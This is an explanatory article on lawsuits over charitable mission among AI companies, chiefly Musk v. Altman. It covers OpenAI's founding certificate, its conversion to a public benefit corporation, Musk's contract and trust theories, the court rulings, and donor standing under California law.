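# Lawsuits over charitable mission as a means of competition between AI companies

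## What is a charitable mission in law, and what was OpenAI's?

A mission-based claim is a legal claim that an organisation broke a duty to pursue the public purpose it was founded or funded for. Such claims are an old part of charity law, and in the 2020s they became part of the competition between AI companies. The leading case is *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI as a charity in 2015 and was one of its largest early donors. He sued it in 2024, a year after starting a rival company, xAI. By then OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was one of the most valuable private companies in the world, and Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a business for private gain. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its mission.

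Time (2026) reported that Musk presented the case to the jury as a fight to stop Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from "stealing" the organisation. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor". Both could be right, since a plaintiff with a commercial motive may still have a valid legal claim.

### Nonprofit corporations and charitable trusts

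An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors, share in the profits and can sue on the company's behalf if the directors breach their duties. A nonprofit corporation also has directors, staff and bank accounts, but nobody owns it. It may charge for its work and end the year with a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus out to the people who run it or back it.

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the certificate that created the corporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Under that certificate, the corporation has no stock. Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a director or any other private person. If it closes, any assets left after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to a government for public use. The bylaws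 make the directors the corporation's only members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, so no outside vote could replace the board.

A charitable trust doesn't require a corporation. One person, the settlor, hands over property that the recipient must use for a stated charitable purpose, and courts enforce that duty. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over *Musk v. Altman*, set out California's test in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). The settlor must show an intention to create a trust, there must be property for the trust to cover, and the purpose must be charitable.

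People understandably confuse the two, because a single organisation can owe both kinds of duty. Whether a gift to a nonprofit corporation creates a trust depends on what the donor gave it for. Gonzalez Rogers relied on the Restatement of Trusts, a scholarly summary of American trust law that courts often follow. Under the Restatement, a gift for a hospital's general purposes creates no trust, but a gift to the hospital for medical research does. The hospital must keep to its own stated purposes in either case, and must also use a restricted gift for the donor's purpose.

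Musk's case depended on this distinction. He gave OpenAI about $38 million and argued that the terms of his donations required it to stay open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI answered that he had given the money for its general purposes. Gonzalez Rogers found a real factual dispute and sent the question to trial, but the jury never decided it.

The legal terms add to the confusion. California's Registry of Charitable Trusts also covers charities that are corporations. On its registration form, a "public benefit" corporation is a charity, but the public benefit corporation (PBC) that OpenAI later set up under Delaware law is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit.

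A charity's beneficiaries are the public, or some broad part of it, but an ordinary member of the public has no stake that a court would recognise. A charity also has no shareholders who could sue when it goes wrong. American states therefore make the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, responsible for holding charities to account. In a memorandum with OpenAI, the office of the California Attorney General (2025) claimed "primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts", for holding charities to their articles of incorporation and for protecting their assets. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it works and holds assets. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring, described the two attorneys general as OpenAI's primary regulators, with power to protect its charitable purpose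 on the public's behalf.

The rule also shields charities. Gonzalez Rogers noted that the California Supreme Court wanted to spare charities "harassing litigation" even as it allowed some other plaintiffs to sue in the 1960s. That concern clearly applies when the person who wants to sue runs a competitor. The drawback is that supervision depends on a public office with many other duties, and on what charities choose to file. On its registration form, OpenAI gave 7 January 2016 as the date it first received assets. Registration was due within thirty days of that date, but the attorney general's office stamped the form on 28 August 2017.

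### The founding documents

Under its 2015 certificate, OpenAI exists to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The results are meant to benefit the public, and OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open sourcing a technology means publishing it so that anyone can use and change it. The corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person".

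The ban on private gain is unconditional, and the article on property backs it up in detail, but the commitment to openness is much weaker. OpenAI need only "seek" to publish, and only "when applicable", a phrase the certificate does not explain. Accounts of the case often omit "when applicable". Gonzalez Rogers left it out when she quoted the commitment in her January 2026 ruling's summary of the founding, which makes OpenAI's promise look stronger than it was.

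The certificate does not mention safety, which later became central to the public argument. The founders did agree in writing that safety "should be a first-class requirement", and in the 2017 form OpenAI told California that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. The certificate also omits the goal for which OpenAI is now best known, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) should benefit all of humanity. The press release of 11 December 2015, which Conn (2015) reposted in *OpenAI Announced*, has different wording again. Its stated goal is to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

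Of these texts, only the certificate governs the corporation. The others are evidence of what founders and donors thought they were agreeing to, which matters a great deal in a dispute over a restricted gift but less in one over the corporation's own purposes.

The directors could also change the certificate, since the bylaws have the members vote on amendments and the members were the directors. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the closing arguments, OpenAI publicly amended the certificate in 2022 and removed the open source language, though a live blog is a weak source for the exact year. Whether such an amendment also frees money that donors gave under the earlier wording is a separate question of trust law.

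### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion at launch, but only about $133 million had arrived by 2021. By 2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would take far more money than donors would give. They argued over what to do. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his electric car company, and he left the board in February 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn what OpenAI called a "capped" return, and profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit. According to evidence in the FindLaw text of the January 2026 ruling, investors had to receive "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit shared in what was left. The nonprofit also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. This left the charity mainly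 with control of the company and a claim on profits that might never come.

Microsoft became the largest outside investor. It invested $1 billion in July 2019, with its profits capped at $20 billion, and $2 billion in March 2021, with a cap of $12 billion. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, it agreed to invest another $10 billion, with a cap of $60 billion that would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. The cap was therefore twenty times the investment in the first deal and initially six times in each of the next two. The 2019 agreement also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to sell one OpenAI model for a year, during which OpenAI could not open source it.

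In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to remove Altman as chief executive, citing a lack of confidence in him. He returned five days later under a reconstituted board.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC, lift the cap on profits and end the nonprofit's control. In exchange, the nonprofit would have received shares and spent the proceeds on separate charitable projects in fields such as science and education. Former employees and outside critics objected. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC and also be a large shareholder.

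The restructuring of 28 October 2025 followed that second plan. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time. At closing the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

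OpenAI describes the Foundation and the company as having the same mission. In Not For Private Gain, critics of the May 2025 version of the plan argued that the directors of a PBC have no duty to put the charitable mission above all else unless the company's certificate imposes one. The Foundation and the company can therefore share a mission statement but have quite different legal obligations.

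| Date | Where the AI work sat | Who controlled it | What investors could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit corporation | Its own board | Nothing: it took donations |
| March 2019 | OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company | The nonprofit | A return up to a cap |
| December 2024 (plan, dropped in May 2025) | A PBC | No longer the nonprofit | Uncapped returns |
| October 2025 | OpenAI Group PBC | The OpenAI Foundation | Uncapped returns on ordinary shares |

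### The parties and their lawsuits

Musk, who also runs Tesla and SpaceX, initially co-chaired OpenAI with Altman. His company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and some later filings call it SpaceXAI. His co-plaintiff is Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has helped run several of his businesses and has four children with him. The defendants are OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft, which Musk accuses of helping OpenAI breach its duties.

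Meta, which owns Facebook and competes with OpenAI in developing AI models, took the mission argument to a regulator. In December 2024 it wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, urging him to stop OpenAI's conversion. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, negotiated with OpenAI over the restructuring and did not sue to block it.

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. According to Fortune (2025), he withdrew that suit in June without explanation and sued again in federal court in August. The new case grew to 26 claims. Just before trial, Fortune (2026) counted two remaining claims. Local News Matters counted three, probably because it included the separate claim against Microsoft. The jury was advisory, so the judge did not have to adopt its verdict. According to DW, Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims.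 The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk then announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

That verdict did not cover OpenAI's counterclaims or Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. The antitrust claims were still pending in July 2026, although MLex, a legal news service, doubted that they would get far before a sceptical judge. According to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025), OpenAI accuses Musk of making misleading attacks in the media and a fake $97.3 billion offer to buy the company, both meant to damage its fundraising. Musk formally answered the counterclaims a year later, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026).

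The other suits among these companies are ordinary commercial disputes with no charitable element. xAI accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets through former xAI employees. A judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged this (Law360, *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*, 2025), and xAI is appealing (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). In Texas, xAI is challenging Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into its devices. It has settled with Apple but not with OpenAI (AppleInsider, *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI*, 2026). Apple has since sued OpenAI over trade secrets (Law360, *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*).

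| Lawsuit | Court | Filed | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's first suit against OpenAI (mission-based) | San Francisco Superior Court | February 2024 | Musk withdrew it in June 2024 |
| *Musk v. Altman* (mission-based, with antitrust and other claims) | US District Court, Oakland | August 2024 | Judge dismissed the tried claims in May 2026; Musk announced an appeal; other claims pending |
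| OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk | Same case | April 2025 | Pending; Musk answered in August 2026 |
| xAI v. Apple and OpenAI (antitrust) | US District Court, Texas | August 2025 | Settled with Apple; continues against OpenAI |
| xAI v. OpenAI (trade secrets) | US District Court, San Francisco | September 2025 | Judge dismissed it in June 2026; xAI appealed in July |
| Apple v. OpenAI (trade secrets) | US District Court, California | July 2026 | Pending |

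## Did the founders' promises bind OpenAI?

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation binds it regardless of who founded it. Musk also wanted a court to hold OpenAI to promises that he said Altman and Brockman had made to him in return for his money and help. American law has two main ways to enforce such promises. A contract makes a promise binding because the other side gave something in exchange for it, while a charitable trust binds the recipient to the donor's purpose because the recipient accepted property on those terms. Musk started with contract in 2024, but by the end of 2025 he relied mostly on trust.

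### The founding agreement

Musk sued in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, alleging that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015. Under the agreement as he described it in the *Complaint* (2024), the new laboratory would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity, and it would be open source, withholding technology only for safety reasons and never for commercial ones. He alleged that OpenAI broke both terms in 2023 by licensing GPT-4, then its most powerful model, exclusively to Microsoft and keeping the model's design secret.

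No single document contained this agreement, so Musk assembled it from several. On 24 June 2015 Altman emailed him a plan for an AI laboratory in which a foundation would own whatever the staff built and use it for everyone's benefit. Musk replied, "Agree on all." The certificate followed in December, with its language on public benefit and open source. Musk also cited later messages in which he believed Altman and Brockman had reaffirmed the deal. He said that for his part he had given more than $44 million, lent the project his name and recruited some of its best people, including Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who became chief scientist.

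A contract needs parties who agree to the same terms, and those terms must be definite enough for a court to tell whether somebody has broken them. It also needs consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange. It doesn't need a signature or a single document. Local News Matters reported that when OpenAI challenged the suit, Musk's lawyers argued that several documents can together make one contract, and cited an earlier case in which a corporate charter had supported a contract claim. As a fallback, Musk also pleaded promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise that somebody reasonably relied on, even without a bargain.

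The terms of the alleged promises were the weak point in Musk's case. Within a week of his suit, OpenAI's lawyers argued in *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024) that the certificate and the emails "on their face show no promises to Musk", and that he had not alleged that his gifts depended on a particular business plan. The argument has force. The certificate is a filing with the state of Delaware, and the June email describes the mission and governance of an organisation that did not yet exist. In an earlier and even looser message, on 25 May 2015, Altman suggested that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" while the staff received "startup-like compensation" if the project worked.

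Musk also pleaded a stronger duty than his documents contain. His version allowed only one exception to openness, for safety, but the certificate's commitment was hedged from the start. OpenAI then published an old email exchange that made the open source term even harder to prove. Sutskever had told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the group got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". SFist's *OpenAI Publishes Old Emails From Musk Showing He Approved For-Profit Venture* (2024) reproduces Musk's whole reply, which was "Yup." The reply shows that Musk never treated openness as absolute, although one word doesn't give up a contractual right and a safety exception might cover what Sutskever meant.

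Lawyers disagreed at the time about Musk's chances. Larry Hamermesh, a corporate law scholar, said in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* that Musk could sue over broken promises because he was a party to the founding agreement. This assumes there was an agreement. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2024) that the claims were unlikely to succeed in court, though success might not be the point for Musk. That autumn another legal commentator, Calderón Gómez, told Fortune (2024) that Musk would be in a very strong position if he had the founding agreement in hand, but Musk had never produced one. Calderón Gómez still saw some merit in the case, because courts might dislike how OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit structure.

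In March 2024 OpenAI filed a demurrer, a motion to dismiss a suit on the ground that the alleged facts, even if true, would not amount to a legal claim. Its lawyers called the founding agreement "make-believe". Plaintiffs usually survive a demurrer, since the court must accept their version of the facts, and Local News Matters thought it unlikely that the whole suit would be dismissed. Musk's lawyers withdrew the suit on a pre-printed form on 11 June 2024, the day before the hearing, so the court never ruled on the demurrer. Local News Matters could not get an explanation from them, and ABC News' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation* had none either. The withdrawal was "without prejudice", which left Musk free to sue again.

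The timing suggests that Musk feared an adverse ruling, but he may simply have wanted a different case. He sued again within eight weeks, with new lawyers and a much wider set of claims. The state court never ruled on whether the founding agreement existed.

### From contract to unjust enrichment

Musk pleaded the agreement again in his federal *Complaint* of August 2024, both as an express contract, which people make in words, and as an implied-in-fact contract, which a court infers from how people behaved. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the express claim and did not let Musk revise it. His lawyers left the text of that claim in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) anyway, explaining in a footnote that other claims relied on its allegations. The implied claim survived into discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

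Gonzalez Rogers required Musk to choose between his implied contract and unjust enrichment claims, and on 9 October 2025 he dropped the contract claim. Eight days later, in a motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) told the judge that Musk had "jettisoned his lead contract claim" because he could not back it up under oath. The public cannot check this because OpenAI filed the relevant testimony under seal. A lawyer might have advised the same choice simply because unjust enrichment is easier to prove.

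Unjust enrichment is easier to prove than breach of contract because it requires no agreement, so Musk no longer had to show who had agreed to what, or when. The plaintiff must show that the defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at the plaintiff's expense. The court then treats the defendant as if it had promised to give the benefit back, which is why lawyers also call the claim quasi-contract.

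When Musk gave up his contract claim, his lawyers conceded that he also had to drop his accusation that Microsoft had interfered with his contract with OpenAI. The idea of a bargain did not disappear entirely, though. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers described the unjust enrichment claim as resting on an alleged implied agreement that OpenAI had failed to keep.

OpenAI argued that a donor who expects a charity to respect his conditions does not expect payment, and so has no claim in quasi-contract. It relied on *Coleman v. Frontier Mission Fellowship*, an unpublished 2023 California appeal in which a man said he had donated his services on condition that a university keep its campus permanently. The court refused to let him recover on that basis. Gonzalez Rogers was not persuaded and let Musk's claim go to trial. In her view, the expectation of payment matters when somebody sues for the value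 of services, and Musk's claim did not concern his services.

### Conditions on a gift

Once the contract claims were lost, the main argument that the founders' promises bound OpenAI was that they had created a charitable trust. Of the trust's three elements, intention was harder to establish than property or charitable purpose.

The property was the money Musk gave, which Gonzalez Rogers put at $38 million, including $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent up to September 2020. The figures of $44 million and $45 million in Musk's first complaint and in press reports came from his side. Musk also wanted to count his time, expertise, reputation and contacts as property. OpenAI gave the orthodox answer that a trust needs property and that skill and labour are not property. The Restatement of Trusts counts both the advancement of knowledge and the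 promotion of research as charitable purposes.

Intention was the main difficulty. California requires a "proper manifestation" of the intention to create a trust, so a hope that Musk kept to himself would not count. He had signed no gift agreement. At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why anyone would put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that the relationship between Musk and Altman was "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025). That may well be true, but Musk then had to prove his terms from emails and memory.

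Musk said there were two restrictions, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it remain open source. Under the Restatement, they created a trust only if they made his gifts specific rather than general. OpenAI offered a useful test from the Internal Revenue Service's instructions to charities, under which a donor restricts a gift only by requiring a use more specific than the broad limits already in the charity's articles. OpenAI argued that Musk's supposed restrictions simply repeated its certificate of incorporation and its charter, a public statement of principles from 2018. Every other donor gave on the same terms.

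OpenAI pointed to its tax returns and audited accounts, which reported no restricted gifts from the sources Musk's money came through. Musk could see these documents and did not object. Most of the money had passed through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, accounts in which a sponsoring charity legally owns the money and the donor only recommends where it should go. Some passed through YC.org, a nonprofit that sponsored OpenAI until it had its own tax exemption. OpenAI argued that Musk could not attach terms to money he no longer owned. The routing also became part of the dispute over whether he had the right to sue. By contrast, when Musk gave OpenAI some Tesla cars, he named the four employees who should have them, and they received them. OpenAI never accepted that the cars were a restricted gift, but the example shows that a donor can easily specify how a gift should be used.

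Musk's condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit could have added something to the certificate, which already said that OpenAI "shall be a nonprofit corporation". The directors can amend the certificate by their own vote, while a trust would put the donor's terms outside their control. The harder problem is what "nonprofit" meant. OpenAI, Inc. has always been a nonprofit and now operates as the OpenAI Foundation, but it moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property into a company whose investors could profit. The condition helps Musk only if "nonprofit" meant that the work itself had to stay inside the charity.

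The open source condition fits the legal test better, since it concerns what the charity does with its results, and a donor could certainly give money for open research alone. But the evidence for it is weaker. Besides the "Yup" email, the certificate qualified the commitment with "when applicable", and OpenAI removed even that commitment in April 2020, five months before Musk's last rent payment. The April 2020 date comes from OpenAI's summary judgment motion and is more reliable than the 2022 date in KTVU's live blog. Under the new text, OpenAI seeks to "distribute" its technology for the public benefit.

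To show that Musk had no special terms, OpenAI's lawyers cited *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), in which the California Supreme Court treated all the assets of a purely charitable corporation as subject to a trust for the purposes in its articles. If that is right, OpenAI is bound by the public commitments in its certificate of incorporation, but it owes them to the public, not to Musk.

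### The assurances and Brockman's notes

The best evidence for Musk comes from autumn 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more money. Gonzalez Rogers set it out in her January 2026 ruling (FindLaw's text), and neither side disputes that the documents are real. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. Musk had his own plans for one, but on 20 September he broke off the talks by email. He told the others they could go and do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would give no more money until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was funding their start-up for free.

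Altman answered the next day: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman told Musk through Zilis that he would like to continue with that structure, and Altman told her much the same. In November, Brockman and Sutskever showed Musk ways to bring in more donations. In January 2018, Brockman was still assuring him that OpenAI would try its best to stay a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". Musk left the board that February but kept paying OpenAI's rent, just under $10 million over the next three years.

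Brockman's private notes, which OpenAI had to hand over in discovery and which Musk's side calls a diary, tell a different story. In September, during the argument over control, he saw "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After a meeting on 6 November he wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted "the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He went on:

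- "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit"
- "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie"
- Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end"
- "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", which would be "pretty morally bankrupt"

Days later, under the heading "our plan", he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

These notes did OpenAI a good deal of damage. They concern Brockman's state of mind, so they matter most to Musk's fraud claim, where the question was whether Altman and Brockman gave assurances they did not mean. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read them as evidence of an intention to deceive. But when Brockman wrote that he "cannot say" something because it would be a lie, he may have been resolving not to say it. That reading is hard to reconcile with his January 2018 message, although "try our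 best" is a much weaker promise than the firm commitment Musk had demanded.

The charitable trust claim depends on what terms Musk attached to his gifts, which Brockman's private notes from late 2017 can't show directly. They do suggest that Brockman thought Musk had at least a moral claim on the nonprofit form. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had a similar instinct in March 2018, when he heard of Altman's commercial plans. "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" he wrote to colleagues. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that others could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was guessing at what donors expected and knew of no actual terms.

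Timing also limits how much the September email helps Musk. In it he set his clearest written condition, that he would give no more money without a commitment. The plan he was rejecting, a for-profit affiliate, was close to what OpenAI built in 2019, which makes it easier to say what he meant by "nonprofit". But the condition could apply only to later gifts. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped his quarterly gifts in August 2017, a month earlier, so roughly three-quarters of the $38 million had already arrived. At best, the email and the replies to it put a condition on the later rent money. For the rest, Musk had to rely on the same 2015 papers that had failed to make a convincing contract.

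OpenAI replied that nobody had promised anything. Its lawyers described the 2017 messages as "expressions of present feeling", since a person can be enthusiastic about a structure in September and later change his mind. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether Musk had identified legally binding promises. By January 2026 she was firmer about the fraud claim. Under California law a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a person who promises without that intention misstates a fact. She treated the objection that the money came before the alleged promises as a question about damages or the deadline for suing.

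### The two rulings

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction in December 2024 to stop OpenAI's conversion before trial. A court grants one only if the plaintiff shows, among other things, that he will probably win. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 4 March 2025. According to Courthouse News, she noted that apart from a series of emails, no contract or gift document set out terms. She rejected OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" of commitments, but the emails did not meet the high burden for an injunction. There was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Whether a charitable trust existed was therefore a "toss-up".

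The judge also wrote that if a conversion broke the law, the public would suffer serious harm that money could not repair, because public money would have paid for the change. She offered a quick trial on the trust claim alone and set the rest of the case aside.

Each side found something to like in the decision. OpenAI (2025) welcomed it as a defeat for Musk's "latest attempt to slow OpenAI down". In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, took the judge to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence. Lovely went further in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* and argued that she would have granted the injunction if Musk's position as a donor had been clear. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, quoted in *A different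 take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, also found her "very sympathetic to Musk".

Grundfest's reading seems the safest. The judge's remarks about harm all depended on a condition she had called a toss-up. Fortune reported at the time that this condition would probably decide the whole case.

The question arose again in January 2026, when OpenAI asked for summary judgment. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reported that at a hearing on 7 January, Gonzalez Rogers said a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk not to convert the company. In her written ruling on 15 January, she found no case law for OpenAI's argument that a condition matching a charity's existing mission cannot create a trust. She reasoned that in the Restatement's hospital example, a gift for research creates a trust even though research is already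 part of what the recipient does, and that the same applies to a condition that a nonprofit, open source organisation stay that way. She declined to consider a "novel, and unsupported" argument from Musk's side that the rule about general gifts applies only to donors from the public and not to founders.

The hospital comparison is the weakest step in her reasoning. A research hospital also treats patients and trains doctors, so a donor who gives money for research limits the gift to one of its activities. A condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit doesn't limit the gift to any activity and is closer to a condition on what kind of organization the recipient will be. Courts might well enforce such a condition if a donor wrote it down, but the hospital example doesn't show that they must, and a higher court could disagree with her.

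The factual dispute that the judge sent to trial rested largely on Musk's word. He testified in his deposition, the sworn questioning before trial, that he had attached the two terms. He also said that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that "the fundamental mission of being a nonprofit open-source company continued". Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, also gave a deposition, which the judge cited on how the money reached OpenAI. When Musk's side recommended a gift to OpenAI, the sponsoring organisations made it. This helped Musk show that the gifts were in substance his, but it is not evidence that they were restricted. The opposing evidence was OpenAI's accounts and tax filings, and Microsoft added that OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with Musk.

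A judge deciding a motion for summary judgment must read the evidence in the way that most favours the side resisting the motion, here Musk, and ask whether a reasonable jury could find for him. She does not choose between witnesses. Musk met that standard, which is lower than the one he had failed to meet in March 2025. The trust claim was one of two that went to trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

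A verdict on 18 May 2026 found that Musk had sued too late, according to Wikiwand's *Musk v. Altman*. This ended the claim without a decision on what terms, if any, came with his gifts. No court has decided whether those gifts created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI broke one.

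## Who may sue when a charity departs from its purpose?

Even if Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, he could enforce it only if he had standing, the right to bring that particular claim to court. Standing is rarely a problem in ordinary lawsuits because the person who suffered the loss sues. But when a charity abandons its purpose, the public bears the loss, and the donors have already given their money away. American courts traditionally left such cases to the attorney general. Gonzalez Rogers let Musk sue anyway, and an appeals court could well disagree with her.

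### Too many plaintiffs or too few

If anyone could sue a charity, charities would spend much of their donors' money on lawyers. Universities, hospitals and churches often make unpopular decisions, and most of the people who object have lost nothing themselves. But if only the attorney general can sue, many breaches will go unchallenged. California had more than 110,000 registered charities with assets of over $850 billion, according to the state Supreme Court's decision in *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023). The attorney general told the court that he could not police them alone and that directors know far more than he does about how a charity uses its money. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law journal article on California's rules, goes further, concluding that enforcing gifts "is not and in reality cannot be a priority" for that office.

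California tries to address both concerns by letting a private person ask the attorney general for "relator status", which is permission to sue in the name of the people. The relator must pay all the costs, and the attorney general can change the complaint, take over the case or drop it at any stage. Guerrero doubted that many people would volunteer on those terms. The attorney general refused Musk's application, so Musk had to show that he could sue in his own right.

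### The California cases

A dispute over a medical school first led the California Supreme Court to widen the range of people who may sue. Since 1914 the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons had trained osteopaths, who put special emphasis on the muscles and skeleton, and it had raised money for that purpose. In 1961 most of its trustees took steps to turn it into a conventional medical school, and three trustees sued the other 23. The attorney general declined to act because he thought the change would not harm the public interest.

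In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, Traynor (1964) called that test "clearly incorrect". A charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also benefit the public. This rule matters in a dispute like the one over OpenAI, because a company can always argue that its commercial success is good for the world. Under *Holt*, that argument would not excuse a departure from the charity's purpose.

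Traynor let the three trustees sue because trustees are few, already have a duty to manage the charity, and are most likely to notice a breach. He thought the fear of harassing suits did not apply to them. Justice McComb dissented, arguing that the statute gave the job to the attorney general alone and that the legislature could have changed the statute if it wished.

Both sides in *Musk v. Altman* could quote *Holt* in their favor. Traynor wrote that donors who direct their gifts to certain purposes have their own interest in addition to the public's. He also repeated an older rule that only a trustee, a beneficiary or somebody with a "reversionary interest" (a right to get the property back) may object to how a trust uses its property. No donor was suing in *Holt*, so neither remark settled whether donors can sue.

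In 1978 the legislature wrote its own list. Under section 5142 of the California Corporations Code, the people who may sue over a breach of charitable trust are:

- the corporation itself, or a member on its behalf
- an officer or a director
- a person with "a reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets
- the attorney general, or a relator

Private plaintiffs must notify the attorney general, who may join the case. The list of people who may sue does not mention donors, so a donor can sue only by keeping some right in the money, such as a contract about its use.

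A donor with such a contract won in 2005. The L.B. Research and Education Foundation had given $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Their signed agreement set out the holder's qualifications, required annual reports to the donor, and provided that the money would go to the university's San Francisco medical school if UCLA broke the terms. The foundation sued, alleging that UCLA had given the post to an unqualified person despite objections from the foundation and the attorney general. UCLA replied that only the attorney general could bring such a claim.

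Vogel (2005), in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, found that the agreement was a contract with conditions and not a trust, so the donor could sue on the contract. She added that the donor could have sued even if it had been a trust, because the attorney general's powers do not shut out the donor "in this type of case". Musk needed this second point, which is weaker because the court did not need it to decide the appeal and because "this type of case" involved a signed agreement with detailed terms and a named fallback recipient. *A Charitable Catch-22* nevertheless treats the decision as apparently beginning a change in California law in favour of donors.

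### Musk as settlor

The other source of support for donors is the Restatement of Trusts. The second edition, on which Traynor relied, ruled out suits by a settlor who had no special interest in the trust. The third edition's section on the subject, which dates from 2012, includes the settlor among those who may sue. According to its commentary, this honours donors' reasonable expectations and improves enforcement.

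Gonzalez Rogers adopted the newer rule in a footnote to her March 2025 decision on the injunction, citing "the modern trend in that direction", and accepted Musk's standing for the time being. Lovely overlooks this footnote in reading the decision to mean that Musk would have won if his position as a donor had been clear.

OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to reconsider in October 2025, and in her January 2026 ruling she gave two reasons for letting Musk sue. He was the settlor of the alleged trust, and the Third Restatement allows a settlor to enforce it. He also had a special interest, the test in *Holt*, because he had kept a right to advise on the gifts and there was some evidence that he had attached conditions to them. The two reasons overlap because, under the commentary to the Third Restatement, every settlor has a special interest. A court that rejected the Restatement's new rule on settlors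 would have to base his special interest only on his right to advise and the evidence of conditions.

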